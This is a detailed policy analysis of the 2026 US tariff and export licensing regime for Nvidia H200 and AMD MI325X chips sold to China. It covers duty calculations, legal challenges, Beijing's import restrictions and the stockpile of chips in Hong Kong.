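Foreign trade zones are another way to avoid duty. Customs law treats these sites inside the United States as outside the country for duty purposes, so a company can normally bring goods into one, work on them and send them abroad without paying. Under the proclamation, covered chips must enter a zone in "privileged foreign status", which fixes their classification on arrival. The duty then applies "upon entry for consumption", meaning when the chips leave the zone and formally enter the US market.

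That wording seems to leave a gap. If a laboratory inside a zone tested an H200 and the exporter sent it straight to China, the chip might never enter for consumption. The administration clearly meant the tariff to apply to such chips, and BIS could ensure that by requiring formal entry as a condition of each license.

### The two performance bands

The tariff applies to goods under customs codes 8471.50 (processing units), 8471.80 (certain other computer units) and 8473.30 (computer parts). Bare integrated circuits normally have a different code, but Nvidia sells the H200 on modules and cards, and other companies build it into servers.

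Within those codes, the duty applies only to a product whose processor falls into one of two bands:

- a TPP between 14,000 and 17,500, with a total DRAM bandwidth between 4,500 and 5,000 GB/s
- a TPP between 20,800 and 21,100, with a total DRAM bandwidth between 5,800 and 6,200 GB/s

The H200 is in the first band and the MI325X is in the second. The limits of each band are exclusive, so a TPP of exactly 20,800, the figure calculated from the MI325X's rounded speed, would put AMD's chip outside the second band. But the annex uses the highest speed the manufacturer advertises, which puts the chip just inside.

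| Chip | TPP | Total DRAM bandwidth (GB/s) | Eligible for case-by-case review | In a tariff band |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| H100 | about 15,800 | 3,350 | yes | no |
| H200 | about 15,800 | 4,800 | yes | yes |
| MI325X | about 20,900 | 6,000 | yes | yes |
| B200 | about 36,000 | about 8,000 | no | no |

The H100's memory is too slow for the first band. If BIS licensed H100s for China, they would have to pass through the United States like H200s, but the importer would not owe the 25% tariff. The H20 is far below both bands, so the tariff did not replace the 15% share that officials had wanted from H20 sales.

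### Exemptions for chips that stay in the country

Importers don't owe the duty on covered chips for seven uses in the United States: data centers; repairs and replacements; research and development; startups; consumer electronics outside data centers; civil industrial uses outside data centers, such as factory robots; and the public sector. The Secretary of Commerce can add other uses that strengthen the American technology supply chain.

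Under the exemptions, a "startup" is an emerging growth company as defined in securities law, which can have annual revenue of more than $1 billion. A "U.S. data center" must need more than 100 megawatts of new electrical load for AI work. If a large, established company put H200s into a new 50-megawatt data center to run a chatbot, it might not qualify for an exemption unless the Secretary granted one, even though the chips would stay in the country.

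Every importer using the three customs codes must declare whether its goods are covered, and an importer of covered chips can claim an exemption by choosing one of seven other headings. White & Case noted that the initial instructions did not specify how to prove the claimed use. In similar programs, Customs requires importers to keep and submit records of what happened to the goods. Without such records, a smuggler could declare that H200s were for an American data center and then send them abroad, avoiding the tariff and the license requirement.

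Importers paid little or no duty on $143.2 billion of computer processing units that entered the United States in the first half of 2026, according to *Exemption that shields US$143 billion of US server imports* (Hsiao, 2026). Like other reports on the tariff, it credits the data center exemption, but the performance bands must explain much of the result. American buyers had mostly moved from the H200 to Blackwell by then, and a Blackwell chip such as the B200 is outside both bands wherever its buyer plans to use it. Removing the exemption would therefore affect few new American data centers unless the administration also widened the bands.

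### The duty on one H200

Suppose that an H200 has a customs value of $20,000. The ordinary US duty on these products is zero, so the calculation is:

$20,000 × 25% = $5,000

No other major tariff applies to chips subject to this duty. The proclamation exempted them from the other Section 232 tariffs and from the "reciprocal" tariffs that Trump imposed on most countries in 2025.

CNAS and heise online's *AI Chips for China* both said the government aimed to collect a quarter of the revenue from these sales. A 25% duty would raise that amount only if the customs value equals the price the Chinese buyer pays, which was reportedly about $27,000. At that price, the $5,000 duty would be 18.5% of revenue, or $1,750 less per chip than a 25% share. The table uses assumed figures to show the effect of the customs value.

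| Customs value | Duty | Duty as a share of a $27,000 sale |
|---|---|---|
| $10,000 | $2,500 | 9% |
| $20,000 | $5,000 | 19% |
| $27,000 | $6,750 | 25% |

Customs normally values imported goods at the price paid for them when they are sold for export to the United States. If a Chinese company's American partner buys H200s from Nvidia abroad and imports them, that price may be close to the full $27,000. If Nvidia imports the chips itself, the price may be what it paid its manufacturers, which is far lower. Customs law adds some costs to that price, but not the cost of design work done in the United States, which accounts for much of an Nvidia chip's value.

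Importing complete servers raises the duty per chip, because the duty applies to the whole server. For example, a server with eight H200s worth $20,000 each and $60,000 of other components would be worth $220,000. The duty would be $55,000, or $6,875 per H200, compared with $5,000 for an H200 imported on its own. Exporters therefore have a reason to send the chips through the United States separately and put them into servers in China.

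The tariff is also due earlier than a share of revenue would be. An exporter would pay a revenue share only after a sale, but an importer owes the duty even if Beijing then blocks the chips or the customer cancels. After what happened to the H20, Nvidia had good reason to keep its chips in Taiwan until it was confident China would let them in.

### Who pays, and how much

The importer is legally responsible for the duty, but contracts can move the cost to someone else. The accounting firm EY advised importers to reassess their contracts and prices because they could not get the duty back (*US Section 232 proclamation imposes 25% tariff on certain semiconductors*, 2026).

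At the $20,000 customs value, the duty is $5,000. Nvidia would keep $22,000 of a $27,000 sale if it absorbed the whole duty, and the Chinese buyer would pay $32,000 if Nvidia passed it all on. The split depends on how much the buyer wants the chip and how good the alternatives are. A company that can otherwise get only Huawei chips will probably pay more of the duty than one that can rent Blackwells abroad. The split can't be worked out from the reported price alone, because it is unclear whether that price includes the duty.

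American chip buyers don't pay this tariff directly, and it may help them slightly. If a Chinese customer offers $27,000 for a chip but Nvidia keeps only $22,000 after the tariff, Nvidia earns more by selling to an American customer for $23,000. This gives Nvidia a financial reason to put American orders first, which the export rule otherwise tries to ensure with certifications that are hard to check.

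Judging by shipments, the government probably collected very little from the tariff in the first six months. Kessler told a House committee on July 14 that there had been "minimal exports of any H200s to China so far", according to AsiaOne's *US official says Nvidia has begun shipping powerful H200 AI chips* (2026). *Nvidia ships first H200 chips to China, but expects no data-centre revenue* (Stan, 2026) reported that in late August Nvidia still forecast no data center revenue from China.

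By November, however, about 600,000 H200s were reportedly in Hong Kong. If all of them came through the United States and had a customs value of $20,000 each, the duty would be about $3 billion. At $10,000 each, it would be half that. Either amount would far exceed the roughly $9 million that a 15% share of Nvidia's licensed H20 sales would have raised.

### Legal doubts

The tariff has a firmer legal basis than the 15% arrangement because it rests on a statute and a published proclamation. It is also harder to attack as an illegal license fee, since Customs collects it whether or not BIS grants a license. But the Congressional Research Service's *Legal Authority for Export Controls and Tariffs on Semiconductor Chips* treats three questions as open: whether Section 232 allows the tariff, whether export control law allows the licensing side of the arrangement, and whether the combination violates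 the ban on export taxes.

Section 232 allows the president to "adjust" imports so that they stop threatening national security. Cassidy Levy Kent wrote that using it to carry out Trump's promise about China would be a "novel use" of the law. BIS requires exporters to bring H200s into the United States, and the government then taxes those imports as a threat to national security. Few of the taxed chips would enter the country without that requirement.

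Courts have nevertheless given presidents wide latitude under Section 232. In *Federal Energy Administration v. Algonquin SNG* (1976), the Supreme Court let the president use the law to charge fees on imported oil. Judges are also reluctant to question a national security finding, even when, as here, it fits the remedy only loosely.

In February 2026 the Supreme Court struck down the tariffs that Trump had imposed under a law on national emergencies. Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, noted that the decision did not directly address his tariff powers under other statutes, but said the Court's discussion of the major questions doctrine might matter in later cases. The doctrine requires the executive branch to have clear authorization from Congress for decisions of great economic or political importance, so it would probably help a challenger more against a broad chip tariff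 than against a duty on two products.

The ban on export taxes seems a more serious problem. In 1998 the Court judged a harbor charge by how it worked, even though the government called it a fee. A challenger could argue that this tariff should be judged the same way. BIS requires exporters to bring the chips into the United States, the proclamation exempts nearly every domestic use, and the bar on drawback stops exporters from recovering the duty when the chips leave. White & Case concluded that the duty was unlikely to apply to chips that would not be re-exported.

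The government can answer that the importer owes the duty on entry, even if the chip never leaves the United States. It can cite the established company with a 50-megawatt data center as a purely domestic buyer who might have to pay. But under the 15% arrangement, the government could also argue that a chip flown straight from Taiwan to China was not exported "from any State". It loses that argument when chips are routed through the United States, because a chip that leaves from California is clearly exported from a state.

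An importer that has paid the duty would have the clearest right to sue, and the Court of International Trade in New York would normally hear the case. Another Lawfare article argued that companies and customers in the AI supply chain could challenge the earlier revenue-sharing conditions, and some of its reasoning about who suffers harm may also apply to the tariff. However, Nvidia and AMD will probably pay most of the duty, and they still have reason to avoid antagonizing the officials who issue their licenses.

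### Plans for broader chip tariffs

The second phase of the Commerce Department's plan could affect far more companies. On January 15, the day the narrow tariff took effect, the department announced a trade agreement with Taiwan that previewed how relief from the second phase would work. According to the National Law Review, Taiwanese companies would invest at least $250 billion in the United States, and Taiwan would provide at least $250 billion in credit guarantees. A Taiwanese chipmaker building an American factory could import up to 2.5 times the factory's planned capacity free of future Section 232 duties during construction, and up to 1.5 times once the factory was finished.

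The proclamation also required the Secretary of Commerce to update Trump by July 1 on the market for data center chips, so that Trump could decide whether to change the tariff. The department had not published the update by August 27, according to *What the US semiconductor tariff does and does not currently touch* (Stan, 2026). Stan cites a study by the Computer and Communications Industry Association, a technology trade group, which estimated that applying the 25% rate to data centers would cost the US economy about $90 billion a year and eliminate 243,000 jobs. The estimate may be high, since the association's members would pay much of such a tariff. It also makes sense only if the tariff covers chips newer than the H200 as well.

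On September 2, Lutnick said the administration was drafting a "targeted" chip tariff. Companies that produced in the United States would not pay it, but others should expect to, according to The Korea Times' *Lutnick* (2026).

In late November, US trade officials moved toward new duties on countries they accused of excess manufacturing capacity, including South Korea. 안 (2026) reported in South Korea's *Electronic Times* that the officials left out semiconductors because Section 232 already covered them. The January tariff was therefore still in force.

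Trump raised the threat again in early December, at a groundbreaking for TSMC's expansion in Arizona. He warned that companies that did not build factories in the United States could face tariffs of up to 300%, depending on the industry, according to *Samsung, SK caught in US chip tariff crossfire* (Lee, 2026). A 300% duty on an H200 with a customs value of $20,000 would be $60,000, more than twice what Chinese buyers were reportedly paying for the chip. To keep the sales going, the administration would have to hold the tariff on China-bound chips at 25% or let exporters reclaim most of the higher duty.

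## Licenses without shipments, January to July 2026

After January 15, a Chinese company could legally buy an H200 only with a BIS export license and Beijing's consent to the import. For most of the next six months, at least one of these was missing. Chinese officials said almost nothing in public, so most accounts of their side come from unnamed people who spoke to Reuters, Bloomberg and The Information. The table marks claims from unnamed sources as "reported".

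| 2026 | US side | Chinese side |
|---|---|---|
| mid-January | rule in force, no license | customs refusing the H200 (reported) |
| late January | no license | first batch approved (reported) |
| late February | first license, for a small number of chips | unclear, according to Nvidia |
| mid-May | about ten buyers cleared (reported) | buyers holding back on Beijing's guidance (reported) |
| mid-July | "very few" chips shipped, according to Kessler | some progress in import reviews (reported) |

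### Beijing's signals in January

Beijing intervened before BIS released its rule. On January 7, The Information reported that the Chinese government had asked some technology companies to halt their H200 orders. Officials wanted to discourage stockpiling while they weighed AI development against support for Chinese chipmakers, according to Reuters' *China Asks Tech Firms to Stop Buying Nvidia H200 AI Chips* (2026). The Information also expected Beijing to require companies to buy Chinese AI chips.

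A day later, Bloomberg reported that China would probably approve some imports within the quarter, according to The Decoder's *Despite Trump's approval, China slows Nvidia chip imports to protect domestic industry* (2026). Chinese companies could buy the H200 for commercial use, but the military, government agencies, state-owned enterprises and operators of critical infrastructure could not. Alibaba and ByteDance were reportedly ready to order more than 200,000 chips each.

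On January 13, the day BIS released the rule, Chinese officials summoned technology companies and told them not to buy the H200 unless necessary. That week customs authorities also told customs agents that the chip was not permitted to enter the country. Both claims come from unnamed sources in *China's customs agents told Nvidia's H200 chips are not permitted, sources say*, a Reuters report carried by The Standard. One source called the instructions "basically a ban for now" but thought they might change.

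Officials left "necessary" vague. The Information reported that they would approve purchases only in special circumstances, such as university research, according to The Decoder's *China reportedly tightens Nvidia H200 restrictions, limits purchases to special cases* (2026).

Chinese companies wanted the H200 and had reportedly ordered more than two million at about $27,000 each, or about $54 billion in total. They had ordered nearly three times as many chips as Nvidia had in stock, and at least twice as many as the US cap would allow by most outside estimates.

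Accounts differ on who would have lost money if Beijing kept the chips out. Some Chinese server makers had reportedly placed non-refundable orders, and Tom's Hardware reported in January that Nvidia was demanding full payment in advance. Nvidia disputed this, saying it did not take payment for undelivered orders.

In late January, Reuters reported that China had approved its first imports. According to Engadget's *US reportedly allows 10 Chinese companies to buy NVIDIA's coveted H200*, the approval covered several hundred thousand chips, and the first shipments were meant for three unnamed internet companies.

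The January reports would all fit a policy of refusing imports by default and making exceptions for chosen buyers, even though they seem to contradict one another. Such a policy would be an unpublished Chinese counterpart to the US presumption of denial. The approval of several hundred thousand chips is hard to reconcile with an outright ban on the H200.

BIS had not yet issued a license when a Reuters report that month called Beijing's hesitation the main barrier to shipments. Nvidia therefore could not have legally shipped an H200 to China, even if Chinese customs would have admitted it.

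### The State Department's objections and the first license

On February 3, the Financial Times reported that the State Department was holding up the licenses. People familiar with the discussions told the newspaper that the Commerce Department had finished its analysis, but that State wanted tougher restrictions to make it harder for China to use the chips against US security interests. According to *Nvidia H200 Chip Sales to China Held Up by US State Department* (Tanna and Mishra, 2026), Chinese customers were not placing orders until they knew whether they would get licenses and on what terms. Reuters could not immediately verify the Financial Times report.

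Under the licensing procedure, the State Department could recommend denial and appeal all the way to the president if Commerce disagreed, so Commerce had good reason to negotiate. When Lutnick insisted a week later that Nvidia accept the license terms, Commerce had already aligned them with the State Department, according to Tahir (2026), in *NVIDIA (NVDA) Must Comply with Strict U.S. Licensing Terms*.

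The delay was not unusually long. If BIS registered an application on January 15, it had until January 24 to refer the application to the other departments, which then had 30 days, until February 23, to make recommendations. BIS issued the first license in February. Unless Nvidia had applied well before the rule came out, State's review took about as long as the regulations allow, and its main effect was probably on the license terms.

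The first official statement about sales came on February 24, when David Peters, the assistant secretary of commerce for export enforcement, testified to the House Foreign Affairs Committee. Representative Sydney Kamlager-Dove, a California Democrat, asked him how many H200s the government had approved for sale to China. Peters said Nvidia had not yet sold any there, according to Bloomberg's *Nvidia Has Sold Zero H200s to China, Top US Export Enforcer Says* (2026).

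Nvidia disclosed its first license the next day in its annual report. The license covered "small amounts" of H200s for specific customers based in China. Kress told investors on Nvidia's *Q4 2026 Earnings Call* (2026) that the company had earned no revenue from these approvals and did "not know whether any imports will be allowed into China". The company's forecast of $78 billion in revenue for the next quarter included no data center computing sales to China. Investors seem to have expected little from the license, since Nvidia's shares hardly moved in after-hours trading, according to Bloomberg's *Nvidia Gets US License for Small Amount of H200 Exports to China* (2026).

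Kress's uncertainty suggests that Beijing had either changed its mind or never given as firm an approval as Reuters' sources thought. If it had firmly approved several hundred thousand chips in late January, Nvidia's chief financial officer should have known four weeks later that it would let some in.

### Ten buyers and a limit of 75,000 chips each

In early March, US officials were also considering limiting each Chinese company to 75,000 H200s, with AMD's MI325 chips counting toward the same limit, according to unnamed sources in Bloomberg's *US Mulls Capping Nvidia H200 Sales at 75,000 per Chinese Buyer* (2026).

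The January rule sets no limit per buyer. Its 50% cap restricts total exports of each chip model, so one company could in principle have bought most of the H200s allowed for China. A limit of 75,000 chips per buyer would spread them among more companies and make it harder for any one company to build a very large cluster. It would also restrict Alibaba and ByteDance to little more than a third of the 200,000 chips each reportedly wanted.

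Nvidia reportedly moved manufacturing capacity away from the H200 in early March. Later that month, Huang told investors that Chinese customers had sent purchase orders and that Nvidia had restarted H200 production to fill them, according to The Next Web's *US clears H200 sales to 10 Chinese firms*.

On May 14, Reuters reported that the Commerce Department had cleared about ten Chinese companies to buy the H200, including Alibaba, Tencent, ByteDance and the online retailer JD.com. At that point, Nvidia had not delivered any. The report, carried by Daily Sabah as *US reportedly clears sales of Nvidia's H200 chips to 10 Chinese firms*, relies on three unnamed people. Two of them said each customer could buy up to 75,000 chips, either directly from Nvidia or through approved distributors such as Lenovo and Foxconn.

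Lenovo confirmed that it was one of several companies approved to sell the H200 in China under Nvidia's license. The Commerce Department declined to comment, and the four named buyers did not respond to Reuters.

The Next Web pointed out that ten buyers with 75,000 chips each could buy 750,000 in total. The BIS licensing records that Mast released in November show that the sources were broadly right, but that BIS had approved at most about 580,000 Nvidia chips as of May 11, three days before the Reuters report. So either some of the ten had approval for fewer than 75,000, or there were fewer H200 buyers than the sources believed.

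Even so, 580,000 is hard to reconcile with Nvidia's quarterly report that month, in which the company wrote that its licenses allowed it to ship "small amounts" of H200s. At $27,000 each, 580,000 chips would bring in almost $16 billion, about a fifth of Nvidia's revenue for the quarter to April. Nvidia may have kept the words "small amounts" from its annual report in February, when it had only one license.

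Nvidia shipped no Hopper data center products to China in the quarter that ended on April 26, according to its quarterly report. This is the best evidence that nothing had shipped by then.

### Beijing's reasons

Chinese authorities gave no reasons for their January instructions, according to Reuters' sources. The customs administration, the industry ministry and the National Development and Reform Commission, which is China's main economic planning agency, did not respond to Reuters that month. The industry ministry and the planning agency did not respond in May either.

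In 2025, China's antitrust authority objected that Nvidia had discriminated against Chinese customers by selling them degraded products to comply with US export controls, according to Nvidia's account of the preliminary finding. That complaint does not apply to the H200, which is the same chip Nvidia sells elsewhere. China's internet regulator also raised concerns that year about a backdoor in the H20, which could apply to any American chip.

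US policy may have made that worry worse. The arrangement that let Washington collect its 25% required the chips to pass through the United States, and Reuters reported that this made Beijing uneasy about possible tampering. Its sources described the route mainly as a way around the legal ban on export fees.

Lutnick gave the clearest on-record explanation of Beijing's position. He told a Senate hearing in April that the Chinese government "has not let them, as of yet, buy the chips" because it wanted to keep investment focused on its own industry. This is a secondhand account of Beijing's motives, but Lutnick had little reason to invent it. His own government had predicted that China would buy the H200 and grow more dependent on American technology, so his explanation made the policy look unsuccessful.

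His account also fits Nvidia's May report to investors, in which the company wrote that the Chinese government had encouraged customers to buy from Chinese competitors and discouraged them from "purchasing, importing, or using" Nvidia's data center products. The company also warned that a Chinese agency had endorsed new efficiency standards for chips in new and renovated data centers, and that officials could apply them in a way that shut Nvidia out.

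Chinese developers were giving Beijing more reason to think it could manage without the H200. Reuters reported that by May, DeepSeek and others were increasingly advertising their use of Chinese chips, including Huawei's. Huang had warned about this in April, though he blamed US export controls for it.

Another explanation is supply-chain security. The State Council, China's cabinet, had recently issued two regulations on the subject, which an unnamed source told Reuters had prompted a government-wide effort to find and remove foreign dependencies in critical technology. The same source said pressure was growing in Beijing to block the H200 orders or vet them closely. Such an effort would be a more lasting obstacle than a customs instruction, because officials who approved a large purchase of American chips would have to justify creating a new dependency. But the link between the regulations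 and the H200 depends on this one source.

Another source said that Chinese companies had pulled back after guidance from Beijing, partly because of changes on the American side, but it was unclear which changes the source meant. Between Beijing's reported approval in late January and the stalled deals in May, Washington had tightened the customer-screening terms and settled on a limit per buyer. Both made the chips less attractive, because a Chinese company would have to disclose more about its customers to the US government, and a large one would get far fewer chips than it wanted. No source explicitly linked these terms to the pullback, but they would explain why Beijing seemed more willing in January than in May.

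The explanations are compatible, and officials in different ministries may have had different ones in mind. The explanation with the most support is that Beijing wanted to protect Chinese chipmakers, which Lutnick and Nvidia both described on the record. That alone doesn't explain the January approval, because Beijing already wanted to protect its chipmakers then.

Nvidia's account became more direct over the summer. In May it wrote that US export controls had "effectively foreclosed" it from the Chinese data center market, although it already had H200 licenses. In its August filing, Nvidia (2026) wrote that the Chinese government had restricted the licensed sales and that the company had been "unable to sell all the products for which we have licenses".

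### The Trump-Xi summit in May

News of the clearances came while Trump was in Beijing to meet Xi. Huang was not on the original list of executives traveling with the president, but Trump invited him at the last minute and picked him up in Alaska on the way. According to The Next Web, people in Washington saw his omission as an attempt to avoid a fight with Republicans who opposed the chip sales.

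The same article reported that Huang would ask Beijing to admit the H200s that Washington had licensed and to relax its export controls on rare-earth magnets and gallium, a metal used in some chips. It predicted that China would ask in return for fewer US restrictions on chipmaking equipment. The article does not identify its source for these requests, and it is not fully reliable on technical matters, since it wrongly ranks the H200 below the H100.

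Huang told the Chinese state broadcaster CCTV on May 14 that he hoped Trump and Xi would build on their good relationship to improve ties between their countries. Asked about the H200 clearances, Bessent said they were a matter for the Commerce Department. Jamieson Greer, the US trade representative, called buying the chips a sovereign decision for China, according to *US Approves Chinese Companies for Nvidia H200 Chips* (2026), published by the investment site Value The Markets.

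Greer's remark suggests that the administration was not treating Chinese purchases of the H200 as Beijing's obligation under the trade truce. Washington therefore had little to demand from Beijing. It had already granted the licenses, and threatening to withdraw them would not have worried Chinese officials who were telling companies not to buy the chips.

The summit did not open the Chinese market. On May 20, after Huang had returned, Nvidia said it was still getting no data center revenue from China, according to Fortune (2026). MLex's *Nvidia excludes China data center revenue from outlook amid H200 delay* (2026) reported that Beijing had not formally approved H200 imports by May 21.

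Some opponents of the policy welcomed the delay. McGuire told Reuters that any deal to sell more Nvidia chips to China would leave fewer for American companies and reduce the US lead in AI.

### AMD's licenses

The sales in China that AMD reported for the last quarter of 2025 were of the MI308, a weaker chip than the MI325X. In February, AMD CEO Lisa Su said recent sales in China depended on a license the government had approved earlier. According to Gairola (2026), in *AMD CEO Lisa Su Says Company Is Not Forecasting Any China AI*, AMD expected $100 million in revenue from China that quarter and assumed no further revenue from there because US licensing remained uncertain.

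AMD's first-quarter results show no sign of a new Chinese market. Its AI chip sales fell slightly from the previous quarter because customers in China bought less, according to Tom's Hardware's *AMD posts record first quarter results*.

The evidence that AMD obtained licenses for the MI325X is indirect. Published accounts of BIS's records do not make clear which model the 300,000 approved AMD chips were. On July 14, Reuters reported that a subsidiary of the Chinese cloud company Kingsoft had permission to use AMD chips that "rival the H200". The report, in The Standard's *ZTE among Chinese firms licensed to purchase Nvidia's H200 chips, documents show*, relies on documents and two unnamed sources.

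That description fits the MI325X much better than the MI308, which AMD designed to stay under the older US limits, so BIS probably licensed at least some MI325Xs. AMD did not respond to Reuters, and there is no record of an MI325X being delivered to China before the end of July.

### Kessler's testimony in July

The documents behind the Reuters report on Kingsoft showed that BIS had also cleared the server maker Maginfra and a unit of the telecoms equipment maker ZTE to buy H200s. Some Chinese cloud companies had recently told partners and clients that they might soon be able to get H200s, which suggested that Chinese import reviews were making progress. China's Ministry of Commerce did not respond to Reuters' questions.

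The same day, Kessler testified to the House Foreign Affairs Committee that "very few shipments against licenses for H200s and equivalents have taken place" and called the quantity "trivial", according to Quaggin (2026), in *US says Nvidia’s H200 exports to China remain ‘trivial’ despite approvals*. "Equivalents" presumably includes the MI325X.

Kessler did not give a number in public. According to AsiaOne, he said the Commerce Department had given Congress a confidential list of H200 applications and their status.

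Nvidia's August filing makes it possible to work out an upper limit. The company wrote that shipments of Hopper data center products to China were less than 1% of its data center revenue in the quarter that ended on July 26. That revenue was $89.0 billion, so the shipments were worth less than $890 million:

$890 million ÷ $27,000 = about 33,000 chips

If Nvidia charged the reported price, it shipped fewer than 33,000 H200s to China that quarter, or less than 6% of the roughly 580,000 Nvidia chips that BIS had approved by May. Kessler's wording suggests the real number was much lower.

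In the same filing, Nvidia reported $7.9 billion in revenue that quarter from China and Hong Kong, nearly twice as much as a year earlier. This figure could be misleading because Nvidia assigns revenue by where its direct customers are headquartered, and the products may have gone elsewhere. The total also includes chips that need no license, such as many gaming chips.

The few H200s that shipped were less profitable than Nvidia had hoped. In May it warned that it might not be able to pass the 25% tariff on to Chinese customers. By August it had reported that it had passed on none of the tariff and did not expect to on later sales.

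Nvidia also recorded a $0.4 billion charge in the six months to July for H200 stock and supplies it no longer expected to need. This was less than a tenth of its H20 charge in 2025, probably in part because it could sell the H200 in other countries, whereas it had designed the H20 for China.

Both Kessler's testimony and Nvidia's filing cover Hong Kong as well as mainland China. If the reports of about 600,000 H200s in Hong Kong by November are correct and the chips arrived legally, nearly all of them must have come after July.

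## First deliveries and the Hong Kong stockpile, from August 2026

In July 2026, as Kessler was telling Congress that H200 shipments were trivial, The Information reported that Beijing was preparing to let some in. Chinese officials had told Alibaba, ByteDance, DeepSeek and other companies that they could get permission to buy limited numbers of H200s for training AI models. For inference, officials wanted them to use Chinese chips first. The approvals might total fewer than 200,000 chips, according to a Reuters summary of The Information's article, published by AsiaOne as *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval* (2026).

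That ceiling is about a third of the roughly 580,000 Nvidia chips that BIS had approved by May, and less than a tenth of the two million that Chinese companies had reportedly ordered.

Reserving the H200 for training makes sense despite the chip's strength at inference, because training is the work for which Chinese developers most need Nvidia. Reuters described the H200 as useful for training, particularly with Nvidia's software. Inference is easier to move to another chip, and demand for it grows with every new user, so the policy would also give Huawei and its Chinese competitors a large and steady market.

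The policy undercuts Huang's main argument for selling the H200. He wanted Chinese developers to build models that run best on Nvidia chips, but a company that trains a model on H200s and serves its customers with Huawei chips has to make the model run well on Huawei's chips too. Critics feared that China would use the H200 to train leading models, which is reportedly what Beijing wanted it for.

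### The August deliveries

By mid-August, ByteDance and Tencent had each received about 10,000 H200s, the Financial Times reported, citing two people with knowledge of the matter. These were the first significant deliveries to mainland China since Trump's announcement eight months earlier, according to Tom's Hardware's *First Nvidia H200 shipments reach China, ByteDance and Tencent take deliveries*. At the reported price of $27,000 per chip, each company's delivery was worth about $270 million.

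China's National Development and Reform Commission had to approve each purchase. The US government also reviewed sales case by case but, unlike China, had published its criteria.

Beijing also wanted most of each company's US-licensed chips to stay outside the mainland, and regulators were steering buyers toward Hong Kong. The Financial Times put each company's US allowance at up to 100,000 chips, so a company with the full allowance would have 90,000 left after a delivery of 10,000.

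In May, Reuters' sources had put the US limit at 75,000 chips per company. BIS records dated May 11 support that figure, showing approvals of 75,000 for several buyers. BIS may have raised the limit over the summer, or the newspaper's sources may have given a less precise figure. No official has explained the difference.

Beijing hasn't said why it preferred Hong Kong, but the US rule left few alternatives. Hong Kong and Macau are the only places outside the mainland where a Chinese company can get case-by-case review. Chips in Hong Kong can also serve engineers in Beijing or Shenzhen over a network, while mainland data centers keep filling with Chinese hardware.

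### Why Hong Kong struggles to power the chips

Hong Kong can't power most of the licensed chips, according to Tom's Hardware. A rough calculation shows the size of the problem. Nvidia rates its own eight-chip H200 server at up to 10.2 kilowatts, or about 1.3 kilowatts per chip once the processors, memory and fans are included:

- one company's remaining 90,000 chips: about 115 megawatts
- 600,000 chips: about 765 megawatts

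Cooling and other losses would add perhaps another third, bringing the total for 600,000 chips to about 1,000 megawatts. Hong Kong's peak electricity demand is roughly 10,000 megawatts, so the city would have to supply about a tenth more power, day and night, to a few buildings for a single type of chip.

Besides enough electricity, a 115-megawatt data center needs its own high-voltage connection and a large site, and Hong Kong is one of the most crowded and expensive property markets in the world. Companies on the mainland can build where land and power are cheap, an advantage Beijing gave up by steering the chips to Hong Kong.

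### 600,000 chips in storage

On November 6, Reuters reported that about 600,000 H200s were in storage in Hong Kong awaiting shipment to the mainland, citing two people familiar with the matter. Beijing had let some chips in over the previous few months but had still not approved large-scale imports. One person said several major internet companies had each obtained about 10,000 chips. Nvidia, the Chinese companies, the Hong Kong government and the two Chinese agencies responsible did not respond to Reuters' questions, according to AsiaOne.

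| H200s for China | Number |
|---|---|
| Ordered by Chinese companies, January (reported) | more than 2 million |
| Approved by BIS, as of May 11 | at most about 580,000 |
| Beijing's ceiling, July (reported) | fewer than 200,000 |
| Stored in Hong Kong, November (reported) | about 600,000 |
| Delivered to the mainland by November (reported) | about 10,000 each to several companies |

If "several" means between three and six, the large companies had received 30,000 to 60,000 chips, well under Beijing's reported ceiling. The pace of deliveries had barely changed since August, when ByteDance and Tencent had already received 10,000 each.

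The size of the stockpile is plausible. In August, the Financial Times reported that Nvidia was holding around 500,000 H200s it had built largely for Chinese customers, and most of the chips in Hong Kong may be the same ones. But the estimated 600,000 chips in Hong Kong are slightly more than BIS had approved by May, even without counting those that had gone on to the mainland. BIS probably issued more licenses after May, though the estimate may also be too high or include chips that arrived without a license.

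The two newspapers' sources also differ on why the chips were in Hong Kong. According to the Financial Times, Beijing wanted companies to install them there, while according to Reuters, they were being stored there on the way to the mainland. Both could be true if companies were told to use the chips in Hong Kong, could not find enough power, and stored them while waiting for Beijing to change its mind.

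### Hong Kong's place in US and Chinese rules

Until 2020, US export rules treated Hong Kong as a separate destination, and some goods could go there without the license required for mainland China. Trump ordered an end to this special treatment in July 2020, after Beijing imposed a national security law on the city. BIS removed Hong Kong as a separate destination that December, and US export licensing rules now treat shipments there as shipments to China.

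An H200 therefore needs the same license for Hong Kong as for Shenzhen, and has to take the same route through the United States. If the 600,000 chips arrived legally, the 25% duty on them is normally already due, even if Beijing never lets them into the mainland.

Moving the chips from Hong Kong to the mainland does not count as an export to another country under US rules. BIS requires a new license for a transfer within China if the user or the use changes. So ByteDance could generally move its licensed H200s from a Hong Kong warehouse to its Guangdong data center without applying again, unless its license specifies a location.

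China, however, treats Hong Kong as a separate customs territory. The stockpiled chips have passed the American controls, but they must still go through mainland customs to enter Shenzhen, and Beijing can stop them there.

The stockpile's location in Hong Kong limits what Washington can do about it. BIS can revoke licenses, but the chips have already left the United States and are a short drive from the mainland. Smugglers would mainly have to evade Chinese customs officers. US officials would then have to find out who was using the chips, a kind of enforcement that CNAS and IAPS considered almost impossible inside China.

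Chinese companies can't easily move the chips to their data centers in other countries either, because the presumption of denial still applies there. Nvidia could take back any chips it still owns and sell them elsewhere, but the H200 is losing value as buyers move to newer chips.

### Prices on the unofficial market

H200s were expensive in mainland China despite the stockpile. By the end of October, a seller was offering a server with eight H200s for more than 6 million yuan, about three times the price a year earlier, a person familiar with the matter told Reuters. Servers with Blackwell chips were on offer for more than 20 million yuan each.

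At about seven yuan to the dollar, the H200 server cost more than $850,000. Eight chips at Nvidia's reported price come to:

8 × $27,000 = $216,000

The rest of the server is expensive too, but it would not normally cost three times as much as its AI chips. Most of the difference is probably a premium for having the chips on the mainland.

The asking price comes from one person's account, which is thin evidence. EconoTimes' *Hong Kong H200 Inventory Awaits Shipment* (2026) notes that nobody has confirmed a sale at that price. The same article cites a university's procurement result from October 21, which listed two H200 cards at 437,350 yuan each, or about $62,000. That result is much better evidence of what a buyer agreed to pay, though it covers only two cards. The price is still more than twice the $27,000 that Nvidia reportedly charged large customers.

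Prices rose even though H200s could now be imported into China legally, while a year earlier they could only be smuggled in. Legal imports were small, and demand for AI computing grew quickly over the year. Reuters attributed the higher prices to the shortage of authorized chips, which sent buyers to intermediaries and indirect routes. US prosecutions of smugglers may have contributed by making those routes riskier.

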